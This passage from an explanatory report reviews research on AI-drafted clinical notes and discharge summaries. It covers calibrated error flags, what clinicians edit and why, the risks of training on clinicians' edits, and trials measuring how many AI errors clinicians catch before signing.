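| 0.8 | 8 | 0.09 | Yes |

Of these four, CARE would choose 0.7, because 0.8 would flag more sentences than the target requires.

The added 1 counts the next document, which nobody has labelled, as if it contained an unflagged error. As long as that document comes from the same mix as the other 99, the probability that it has an unflagged error is at most 15%, averaged over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. This technique, called conformal risk control, works even if the judge's scores aren't accurate probabilities, and it could also calibrate other scores, such as groundedness scores.

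With a 15% target, about one draft in seven can still reach the reviewer with an unflagged error. Bedi and colleagues call it a moderate target for their experiments and don't recommend it for clinical use. A hospital can choose a lower target, but this produces more flags.

### Two thresholds for omissions

CARE flags a source sentence as a likely omission if its importance is at least a threshold τ (tau) and its non-coverage (1 minus its coverage) is at least a second threshold γ (gamma). CARE limits the average share of a document's omissions that go unflagged, so missing one omission out of 20 counts as 0.05 rather than as a complete failure.

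Calibrating the importance threshold alone does not guarantee that the flags will meet the target if a coverage threshold then removes sentences that the draft already contains. The judge will wrongly mark some omissions as covered. Suppose the calibration documents have 100 omissions and the importance threshold lets 88 through, which misses 12% and is within the target. If the coverage threshold then removes 20 of those 88, the flags miss 32% of omissions, and the calibration would not have detected the increase.

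Bedi and colleagues tried this shortcut on five summarising tasks. The average share of missed omissions was between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the 15% target every time. The two thresholds therefore have to be calibrated as a pair:

1. List 441 pairs of thresholds, from the loosest to the strictest, before looking at any results.
2. Starting with the loosest pair, run a statistical test of whether the calibration data rule out an average miss rate above 15%.
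3. Stop at the first pair that fails the test.
4. Among the pairs that passed, use the one that flags the fewest source sentences.

Testing the pairs in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the probability of approving any bad pair to 5%. Searching all 441 pairs for the best-looking results would probably turn up some that did well by luck.

The omission rule needs at least 19 calibration documents because of this stricter guarantee. If a pair's true average miss rate were 15%, the probability that it would miss nothing would be at most 0.85 for one document and 0.85ⁿ for n documents. That is 5.4% for 18 documents, which is just too high, and 4.6% for 19. If no pair passes, CARE flags the entire source, which is safe but useless. The rule for unsupported statements could work with as few as six documents because it limits only the average risk across possible calibration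 sets.

The minimum of 19 calibration documents is far too few in practice. With 25, CARE flagged an average of 99 of the roughly 115 source sentences per hospital course, and with 100 it flagged 79. Bedi and colleagues found that 50 to 100 documents brought the workload close to the level with their full calibration set.

### How much the reviewer has to read

Bedi and colleagues used drafts from Llama-3.3-70B and randomly split each set of documents into calibration and test documents 100 times. Missed errors averaged below the 15% target on all five tasks, for both kinds of flag. Each column for flagged sentences gives their average number per document and their share of the text.

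| Task | Draft sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | Source sentences flagged | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes from dialogues | 3.7 (14%) | 88% | 15.2 (29%) | 89% |
| Radiology impressions | 1.2 (24%) | 83% | 2.1 (26%) | 90% |
| Hospital courses | 2.3 (14%) | 86% | 71.4 (62%) | 90% |
| Discharge summaries | 8.1 (23%) | 95% | 235.8 (66%) | 91% |
| Abstracts of research articles | 1.0 (8%) | 86% | 122.4 (72%) | 92% |

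The flags on draft sentences look practical. They caught 83–95% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported, and the reviewer had to check only 8–24% of the draft. The error rates that Bedi and colleagues report imply that about a fifth to a half of these flags were correct. A reviewer would reject most flags, but could do so fairly quickly if each had a source link.

The omission flags are much less useful on long sources. For a discharge summary, the reviewer would have to read 236 flagged sentences out of about 359 in the source (66%), which is most of the reading that the summary was meant to save. Flagging the same share of sentences at random would catch about 66% of the omissions. About 19% of the flagged sentences repeat earlier ones because clinicians copy text from note to note, but hiding the repeats would still leave roughly 190 to read.

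The load is heavy partly because sentences so easily count as uncovered. For hospital courses, CARE uses thresholds of 0.30 for importance and 0.05 for non-coverage. A single "partial" among the judge's five answers gives a non-coverage score of 0.1, which is already above the threshold. A higher non-coverage threshold would have missed too many real omissions, so reducing the load requires a better judge.

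Even after calibration, a weak judge can meet the target only by flagging almost everything. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run itself, met the target for unsupported statements by flagging every sentence in every draft. A method based on embedding similarity flagged 44–95% of draft sentences. Its embeddings came from a plain BERT network, so a network made for comparing sentences might do better.

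The results also depend on the model that writes the draft. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote the visit notes and hospital courses, CARE flagged 37–62% of the sentences, compared with about 14% for Llama. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the judge rated more of these sentences as only partially supported. The newer models may draw more inferences, which a strict judge penalises but a clinician might accept. A hospital that uses a recent model shouldn't expect the low workload in the table.

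Scoring is cheap for most documents, at about $0.08 for a hospital course and $0.003 for a radiology report. Scoring a long discharge summary costs about $0.87, most of it for judging the importance of each source sentence five times.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The 15% limit is an average over many documents, so an individual document can exceed it. In the tests, 94% of discharge summaries and 63% of hospital courses had at least one unflagged omission. Visit notes usually had few omissions or none, and CARE missed none in most of them. But in about one visit note in 20, it missed at least half of the omissions.

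The limit also applies only to the average across patients, not to each group. If CARE missed 60% of omissions for one patient in ten and 10% for everyone else, the average would still be 15%. A group with unusual records, such as patients who need an interpreter, could fare much worse than the overall figure, and the calibration would not reveal it.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the documents change. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on shorter discharge records and tested on longer ones, 17.5% of drafts had an unflagged unsupported sentence, compared with 12.7% when they split the records at random. Omission thresholds held up better. They stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases when moved from one task to another, partly because the strict test creates a wide safety margin. A hospital that changes its summarising model, note templates or mix of patients should still recalibrate.

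All of these limits refer to errors as GPT-5 labelled them. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents, and on visit notes GPT-5 identified only 48% of the sentences they considered unsupported. CARE's flags still caught 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported across all 46 documents, apparently because the thresholds were loose enough to include many borderline sentences. This is encouraging, although CARE had used most of these documents for calibration. The clinicians disagreed about which omissions were important enough to count, and the miss rate for omissions from visit notes was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

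Bedi and colleagues print in full a visit note in which CARE flagged six of 33 sentences. According to GPT-5's labels, only two of those flags were correct. One of the supposed false alarms was an instruction to schedule a follow-up appointment, but the doctor in the dialogue never mentions one, so GPT-5's label seems wrong.

In this case the judge disagreed with a wrong label. Mistakes that both models make are more dangerous, and they are likely because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same model family. GPT-5-mini rated seven of the 19 visit-note sentences that GPT-5 had wrongly passed as fully supported. In a simulation where the missing labels were for errors the judge also missed, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged error rose to 27%. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid this, and labelling 50 to 100 documents seems affordable for a hospital.

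### The clinician study

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags help people. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 visit notes and hospital courses, which were randomly assigned to appear with or without flags. The clinicians read the source and the draft, highlighted important source sentences missing from the draft, and edited the draft. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so the study doesn't test the thresholds used for the results above.

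| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 38 | 37 |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% is the study's main result, but it counts every flagged omission as found, even if the clinician ignored the flag. If clinicians find 50.4% of omissions unaided and CARE independently flags 56.7%, the two together cover about 78.5%, nearly the same figure, without any clinician looking at a flag. The flags and the clinicians tended to find different omissions, which is a good reason to combine them, but the result doesn't show that the flags changed what the clinicians did.

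The clinicians' own highlights are better evidence on that point. Their share of omissions rose by 9.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). All three improved, but by very different amounts:

| Clinician | Highlighted without flags | Highlighted with flags |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 70% | 71% |
| C2 | 63% | 76% |
| C3 | 20% | 33% |

C3 found few of the labelled omissions in either condition, because C3 either missed them or had a different idea of what a summary needs. There were too few readers to tell which is more typical of clinicians.

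The flags did not measurably improve the final text. Editing cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags, according to GPT-5's relabelling of 70 edited summaries. The extra omissions that clinicians highlighted apparently didn't lead to extra sentences in the summaries. One explanation is that clinicians reasonably decided most of the flagged content wasn't worth adding. Each document had an average of 25 omission flags, and only 17.7% of them matched GPT-5's labels. The clinicians were no more selective by this standard, since 15.2% of their own highlights matched. They also highlighted about half of the flagged sentences, so they didn't simply ignore the flags.

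Another explanation is that highlighting and editing were separate tasks, and the clinicians put less effort into the editing. The study can't settle this, because the software didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, and no clinician rated the edited summaries.

The result for unsupported sentences is similarly unclear. Clinicians corrected 56% of them in documents with flags and 47% in documents without. But within the documents with flags, they corrected 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags are unlikely to explain the higher overall rate in those documents.

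The flags added no time to the review, which is encouraging because 25 extra marks per document could easily have slowed it. In six survey responses, clinicians rated the helpfulness of the red flags at 3.7 out of 5 on average and the omission flags at 3.5. One clinician reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch and therefore relying less on the flags.

### Where flags are worth using

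Flags on draft sentences are probably ready for trials in routine care, at least where a hospital can calibrate them on its own documents. These flags are few, each concerns a specific claim, and a reviewer can resolve most of them by reading a line or two of the source. The main uncertainty is whether reviewers will act on them. A trial could measure this by planting errors and comparing the final texts.

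Omission flags seem practical only for short sources so far. A clinician can look over 15 sentences from a consultation, or 2 from a radiology report. For long hospital records, a tool could show a short list of the most likely omissions, as Lin and colleagues did in their review. Their detector was trained to estimate the importance of source sentences by predicting which ones clinicians included in summaries written before language models were in wide use. It then lists the most important sentences that the new draft doesn't cover. Clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from its lists, compared with 3.3 from a system that relied on a language model throughout.

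A short list keeps the work manageable but doesn't limit how much it misses. Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study marked about 16 omissions per hospital course, so a list of ten could not have included them all. Still, reading ten sentences could do more good than skimming 71, and too many alerts can wear down a reviewer's attention. The two approaches can also be combined, because CARE can calibrate any importance score. A score that better separated important sentences from the rest would reduce the number of flags needed to reach the same target.

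Developers could also make the targets reflect harm. CARE currently counts all omissions equally. In the printed visit note, one of the two labelled omissions was the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems, and missing it would count as much as missing a repeat potassium test. Bedi and colleagues point out that the method could give dangerous omissions more weight, but their datasets had no clinically validated weights. Until such weights exist, a hospital could set a stricter target for documents where a missed item could cause serious harm, such as discharge medication plans, and accept the extra reading.

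## The editable draft and what clinicians change in it

Source links and error flags only help a patient if the clinician then changes the text. Most tools present the draft in a text editor, where the clinician can correct a dose, add a missing test or delete a paragraph before signing. The software can save both versions, so developers can use the edits to measure the draft's quality and to train the next model. The edits are imperfect evidence for both purposes because clinicians edit for many reasons besides error and leave some errors in place.

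### From draft to signed note

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians at the University of California, Irvine use notes drafted by ambient scribes. The scribes draft up to four sections of a visit note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians choose which sections to insert into the note in Epic, so they can accept the drafted history but write the plan from scratch. They then edit the inserted sections and sign the note.

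In the Stanford trial of AI-drafted hospital course summaries, physicians often used none of the draft. The final note contained AI-written text for only 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about their editing. Some had to copy and paste text because Epic files each plan under a diagnosis and the draft did not fit that structure. Others wanted to ask the model for a specific change instead of retyping the text.

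Most published studies of editing rely on logs that record the draft, the final text and sometimes the time spent. These logs don't show why a clinician changed a sentence or whether anyone read the unchanged sentences.

### Edit distance

Edit distance puts a number on the difference between two texts. A common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, researchers at New York University adjusted it for length:

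percentage edited = 100 × Levenshtein distance / characters in the longer text

The invented patient's draft contains the sentence "History of multiple sclerosis.", although "MS" in the record means mitral stenosis. Here are two edits a clinician might make:

| Edited sentence | Distance | Longer text | Percentage edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of mitral stenosis. | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| The patient has a history of multiple sclerosis. | 19 | 48 | 40% |

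Correcting "multiple sclerosis" to "mitral stenosis" takes eight character changes, five in the first word and three in the second. The rewording takes 19, because it adds 18 characters and replaces a capital letter. It does no harm itself, but it scores higher than the correction and leaves the wrong diagnosis in the summary. Some vital corrections score even lower. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg adds two characters, or 0.1% of a 2,000-character hospital course.

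The New York researchers also measured semantic change, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole text before and after editing. Much of the rewording has little effect on this measure, but correcting one disease in a long document may hardly change it either.

Their experiment illustrates that the amount of editing can be a poor measure of accuracy. Ten resident physicians revised two hospital-course summaries for each of 100 admissions, one drafted by GPT-4 and one written by the patient's own physicians. The residents had ten minutes with the record and three minutes for each text, and they didn't know which was which. They edited 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, with average semantic changes of 2.4% and 4.9%. The researchers concluded that the AI drafts were closer to their quality standard.

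Attending physicians then compared the edited versions and found the AI-written courses more complete but slightly more prone to invented or erroneous content. When rating such content, they preferred the physician's version in 52 of 200 ratings and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the preferences for the physician's version were slight, and the attendings attributed many of the faults to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The drafts that needed less editing still ended up with somewhat more errors.

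### What clinicians change

Guo and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes at Irvine, which two vendors' scribes had drafted for 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. A program aligned each pair and marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements of words. Eight researchers then labelled 713 edits, each covering one or more whole sentences. Correcting "multiple sclerosis" to "mitral stenosis" would count as two word replacements but one edit.

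| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

An edit could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Some edits clearly affected the patient's record of care. Clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency visit, the severity of a narrowing, and the name or frequency of a drug. In one note, a clinician changed a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease, to a suspected drug rash after a negative test.

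But the table counts edits, whether or not they corrected an error. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct, so removing a true but unnecessary test result would still count under tests. Their scheme also had no label for shortening or rearranging text, although clinicians often did both, so the table probably understates stylistic editing. The researchers grouped changes in certainty with style, but changing "due to" to "likely due to" can keep a guess from entering the record as a diagnosis.

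All 200 notes contained at least one edited section, so the comparison can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. The specialties also differed in what they added. Hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with measurements for each finger, while cardiologists specified how much exercise brought on a symptom, so a single standard draft is unlikely to suit both.

### Why they change it

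The interviews help to explain these patterns. Guo and colleagues sorted the clinicians' reasons into four groups:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Professional style and easier review | 26 of 30 |
| Specialty detail and completeness | 25 of 30 |
| Billing, legal protection and suitable certainty | 25 of 30 |
| Accuracy of the record | 17 of 30 |

Fewer clinicians mentioned accuracy than any other reason, but some of the accuracy problems were alarming. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy, and the scribe included that conversation in the note.

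Edits for billing and legal protection often don't correct a model error. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note recorded the weeks of physical therapy that an insurer requires before approving an operation. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, in case the diagnosis later changed. In other cases the model had overstated the evidence by turning a possibility the clinician mentioned aloud into a firm diagnosis.

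Clinicians also added negative findings, such as symptoms the patient had denied, when they remembered asking about them but the draft left them out. Many tried to prevent such gaps by saying more during the visit. If a patient pointed to a rash, the clinician would say aloud that it was on the right arm so the scribe could record it.

The interviewers showed participants examples of common edits, which may have prompted some answers. Nearly all participants frequently used one scribe, Abridge, in outpatient clinics, and two co-authored the study. People who had given up on the tool might have ranked accuracy higher.

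### How much they change

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so the median does not represent most of them well.

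The vendor divided the number of word edits by the number of words in the final note, so two physicians who make equally large changes can get very different scores. Cutting a draft from 100 words to 40 gives a score of 150%, unless the software caps the result, while expanding one from 40 words to 100 gives 60%.

The physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own visits, mostly on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they gave at least one error a harm rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. One such error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. These are self-reports by volunteers, and they leave out any errors the physicians overlooked.

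Heavy editing was not associated with more reported errors. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors, yet they reported no error above negligible risk in any of the 26 drafts they rated. The sample included only three of these doctors, and the drafts they rated may not be the ones whose edits were measured. Still, they probably edited heavily more out of preference than because the drafts were unsafe.

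*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 online survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used ambient scribes. Of these users, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their documentation, 41% said they correct nearly all of it, and 16% said they correct a tenth or less.

The two larger groups may overlap, in which case many doctors are editing notes that contain no error. But Blease and colleagues did not compare the answers with actual notes, and doctors have a reason to describe themselves as careful. The sample probably also over-represents doctors comfortable with digital tools. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% thought the implications were significant to critical. Users most often reported extra errors in consultations with several people in the room (38%), which fits the misattributions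 clinicians at Irvine described.

### Whether editing improves the text

To find out whether editing helps, researchers have to compare the edited note with both the draft and a manually written note. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons at a hospital in Seoul in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians manually wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited a model's drafts for the same cases in random order. Three other physicians rated each manual note, draft and edited note from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

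| | Manual note | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median writing time | 69.5 seconds | – | 32.0 seconds |

The edited notes were better than the manual ones on every measure and took less than half the time. The physicians may have been faster partly because they had written up the same cases earlier that day. Compared with the unedited drafts, the edited notes were more concise but less complete and less correct, and no more useful.

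Brevity is a good explanation for the lower completeness. Physicians who shorten a draft will remove some details that a rater would have liked to see, which can be sensible if the next reader is in a hurry. Brevity explains the lower correctness less well, because cutting a true sentence shouldn't make the remaining ones false. Raters might have treated a missing detail as an inaccuracy, or the physicians might have introduced mistakes.

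The drop in correctness could also be an artefact. It is only 0.07 points, and the raters agreed less about correctness than about anything else. They also saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, so they may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, the edited notes still scored higher than the drafts on conciseness, but no other difference was statistically significant. That analysis had far fewer ratings, so it can't rule out a small drop in correctness.

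A check of the 50 drafts found one clear invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The physicians had just written their own notes on the case, so the invention should have been easier to spot than in ordinary work. The check also found six omissions, but the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 corresponding manual notes, so most were probably unimportant.

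Editing habits varied here too. The notes five physicians edited stayed closer to the draft's wording than to the physicians' own earlier notes. The sixth rewrote so much that the edited notes were at least as close to the manual notes as to the draft.

Editing may help more when clinicians spend longer on it and have specific instructions. In the clinician study by Bedi and colleagues, editing reduced omissions, but the clinicians were told to look for missing content and took about 20 times as long as the Seoul physicians, who spent half a minute on each note. When the draft is good and physicians spend so little time on it, their edits may mostly shorten it.

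### Whether doctors would sign the draft

Some studies ask doctors whether they would approve a draft, without having them edit it. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, asked four resident physicians at Imperial College Healthcare in London whether they would sign summaries written by GPT-4. When they could answer only "yes" or "no", the physicians refused 20 of 43. The team then improved the model's instructions and added the answer "yes, with minor changes", and refusals fell to 7 of 39. In the final test of nine summaries, the physicians answered "yes" to three, "yes, with minor changes" to five and "no" to one.

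Imperial College London also describes a much larger study of 1,294 real hospital stays. Half had a summary drafted by GPT-4o mini, and half had the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing who or what had written each one. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, adds that the stays came from five hospital sites between September 2022 and September 2023, and that the doctors could check the summaries against the full records.

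| | 645 AI drafts | 649 clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with minor changes or none | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The AI drafts also scored better for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. The results are strong evidence that a fairly small model can write summaries that doctors prefer to those from ordinary practice. But the doctors rated the drafts as the model had written them and did not have to find and fix the errors during a shift, so we can't draw conclusions about editing from these results.

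Doctors withheld approval from only 8% of the AI drafts, but 26.2% had a harm score of 3 or more for the clinical summary. If both figures cover the same drafts, doctors approved at least 18% of the drafts despite such a score. They may have expected to fix the problems while editing, since even a serious error such as a wrong dose takes little typing to correct.

The stays were short, with a median of three days, so longer admissions might be harder for the model to summarize. The result also depends on the quality of the clinicians' summaries used for comparison. A draft that improves on hurried writing in one hospital could be worse than what clinicians write in another. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital and found the AI versions more concise but less complete. Both reviewers trusted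 the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

### Edits as training data

Developers can turn edits into training data by treating the edited text as the right answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable, given the record. It does this by reducing

loss = −log P(edited text | record)

Suppose the invented patient's doctor phones the laboratory and adds "Potassium 4.1 this morning" to the draft. The statement is true, but the result isn't in the record the model received. The model can't learn to phone the laboratory, so training on this edit would make it more likely to write a plausible potassium value without evidence.

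*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) calls a clinician's edit ungrounded when nothing in the model's input explains the clinical change. The team studied drafts of the assessment and plan from 30,000 visits and estimates that more than 45% of clinician-edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. Jeong and Byun did the work as interns at Abridge, which has an interest in learning from edits but also rare access to them.

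Because real edits are confidential, Jeong and colleagues simulated edits using public hospital records. Three small open models drafted hospital-course summaries. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a clinician had written for the same patient. The researchers trained each model on the edited drafts and scored its new summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy against the source notes.

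| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.92 | 1.95 |

During the same training, the summaries began to share more medical terms with the clinicians' versions. For Gemma, the score for shared terms rose from 0.229 to 0.359. A developer who only compared the model's output with clinicians' text would have concluded that the training worked.

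The proposed remedy is to have GPT-5.5 label each edit and have software undo the ungrounded ones before training. Training on the filtered edits largely preserved accuracy, and the models still covered more of what clinicians consider important. For eight of ten admissions, nurse practitioners judged the original model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on all edits. For nine of the ten, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded as the original model's.

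Stylistic edits are harder to filter. Doctors disagree about style, such as whether to use bullet points, so a model that learns from all their preferences may not suit any of them. Jeong and colleagues tried to remove edits that reflected personal preference, but GPT-5.5's labels for these matched the experts' in only 13 of 25 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Its labels for grounding were better, agreeing with clinicians' judgements in 78% of the edits checked for one model.

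A doctor can also add an error. If the doctor mistypes apixaban 5 mg as 50 mg, a filter has a fair chance of catching it, because the record contradicts the new dose. Errors the doctor overlooks are a bigger problem. If a doctor signs a draft that still contains an invented "Chest X-ray normal", the sentence enters the training text as if the doctor had checked it. The filter examines only edits, so it would miss the sentence, and training would make the model more likely to invent normal X-ray results.

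The simulation can't show how much damage this would do, because GPT-5.5 had a finished reference for each draft and was told to match the reference's content. A busy clinician has no such reference and will miss more. Real edits could therefore be worse training material than the simulated ones, even after filtering.

Another method, preference learning, trains the model to favour the edited version over the draft. An error the clinician missed appears in both versions, so this training should do little to reinforce it, but it would still reward clinicians' additions that the record doesn't support. With either method, developers should check all of the edited text against the record before training on it, including unchanged sentences.

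## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the errors

A saved edit shows that a clinician changed a sentence, but not which of the untouched sentences were wrong. To measure how well clinicians catch errors, someone has to know about every error in the draft, including those that got through. The catch rate is then

catch rate = errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed)

To measure the share of errors that clinicians catch, researchers need to know how many errors the drafts contained. They can plant the errors themselves, or they can check real drafts against the source record and see which errors remain after sign-off. Feedback from ordinary use shows only the errors that clinicians noticed and reported. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* describes the Stanford trial of drafted hospital courses as a ten-week pilot with eleven physicians.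 In that trial, careless readers would have made the tool look more accurate than careful readers would, because they would have reported fewer errors.

### Discharge documents in a children's emergency department

The most direct evidence comes from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October 2026 medRxiv preprint on a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates and started the other group's from drafts by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with template-based documents and 58 with model drafts.

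The researchers searched the signed documents for errors the model had made itself, rather than errors planted for the study. The clinicians were working in the department and presumably had the chart and a recent memory of the child, which are close to the best conditions for review. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts.

| Kind of error | In the drafts | Corrected | Left in | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
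| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The pooled catch rate of 55% depends heavily on the mix of errors and doesn't match the rate for either kind. The same clinicians would have caught about 77% of the errors in drafts with 40 unsupported additions and 4 wrong expansions, but about 32% in drafts with 4 additions and 40 wrong expansions. A hospital that compared two products by their pooled catch rates might mainly be measuring how many abbreviations each one expands.

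The counts are small, but the gap is probably not due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals, about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for expansions, don't overlap. However, they assume that the errors are independent. If the model repeatedly misread one abbreviation that the department uses every day, and the clinicians repeatedly missed the mistake, the same oversight would be counted many times.

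The invented patient's draft contains an unsupported addition, "Chest X-ray normal", and a wrongly expanded abbreviation, "History of multiple sclerosis". In that record, "MS" means mitral stenosis. At the trial's rates for these two kinds of error, a clinician would delete the X-ray statement about four times in five but correct the diagnosis only about one time in four. Yet the wrong diagnosis seems more dangerous, because it replaces a heart valve disease with an unrelated illness.

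The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. Twenty known errors remained in the model-assisted documents, so presumably most were mistakes that another doctor would recognize or that made no difference to the child's care. But 58 model-assisted documents are too few to rule out serious errors being fairly common. If a share p of such documents contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 58 would be (1 − p)⁵⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a serious error in one document out of 20.

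The trial was designed mainly to measure how well families understood the visit afterwards. Their understanding was practically the same in both groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The catch rates are a by-product and cover only errors that the researchers found. Clinicians probably also missed errors that were too subtle for the researchers to find, so the true rates may be lower.

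### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

A much more encouraging figure comes from speech recognition, which turns a doctor's dictation into text. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% as the effect of human review. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), where they are the percentages of notes with at least one such error. Physicians did only the last part of the reviewing.

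Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Speech recognition software produced a first draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. For the study, a pharmacy or medical student transcribed each recording, replaying it at different speeds to establish what the physician had said. The researchers counted any difference from this transcript as an error. Two physicians then judged which errors could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, including for billing or in a lawsuit.

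| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors. The physicians then removed 49% of those that remained. The 49% is a net figure, because physicians can also introduce errors while editing.

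AI-written summaries usually reach the clinician without a transcriptionist in between, so the 49% figure is more relevant. If the physicians had received the raw text and removed the same share of errors, about 240 significant errors would have remained in the 217 notes instead of 21. They would probably have removed a somewhat larger share, because some mistakes in raw speech recognition are glaring. In one note, the software transcribed an instruction to follow up in 3 to 5 days as "neck veins are evaluated". Still, Zhou and colleagues warn that leaving all the editing to clinicians may increase errors if they can't review their notes adequately.

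Their counts also show which errors tended to remain after the physician's review. The rows in this table overlap because a missing word can also be part of a diagnosis.

| Type of error | After the transcriptionist | After signing | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 31 | 12 | 61% |
| Medication | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Clinically significant | 41 | 21 | 49% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
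| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| Diagnosis | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| All errors | 461 | 328 | 29% |

Physicians corrected most of the nonsense but few of the missing or added words, which often leave a sentence that still reads well. In one note, the software dropped "PRN", meaning "as needed", from an oxycodone prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. Physicians were also much better at correcting medication errors than diagnosis errors. Those two counts are too small to show much on their own, but the weak result for diagnoses fits the paediatric trial, where clinicians left most wrong expansions uncorrected.

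The physicians removed 49% of the clinically significant errors and about 27% of the rest, so an error's importance made some difference to whether they removed it.

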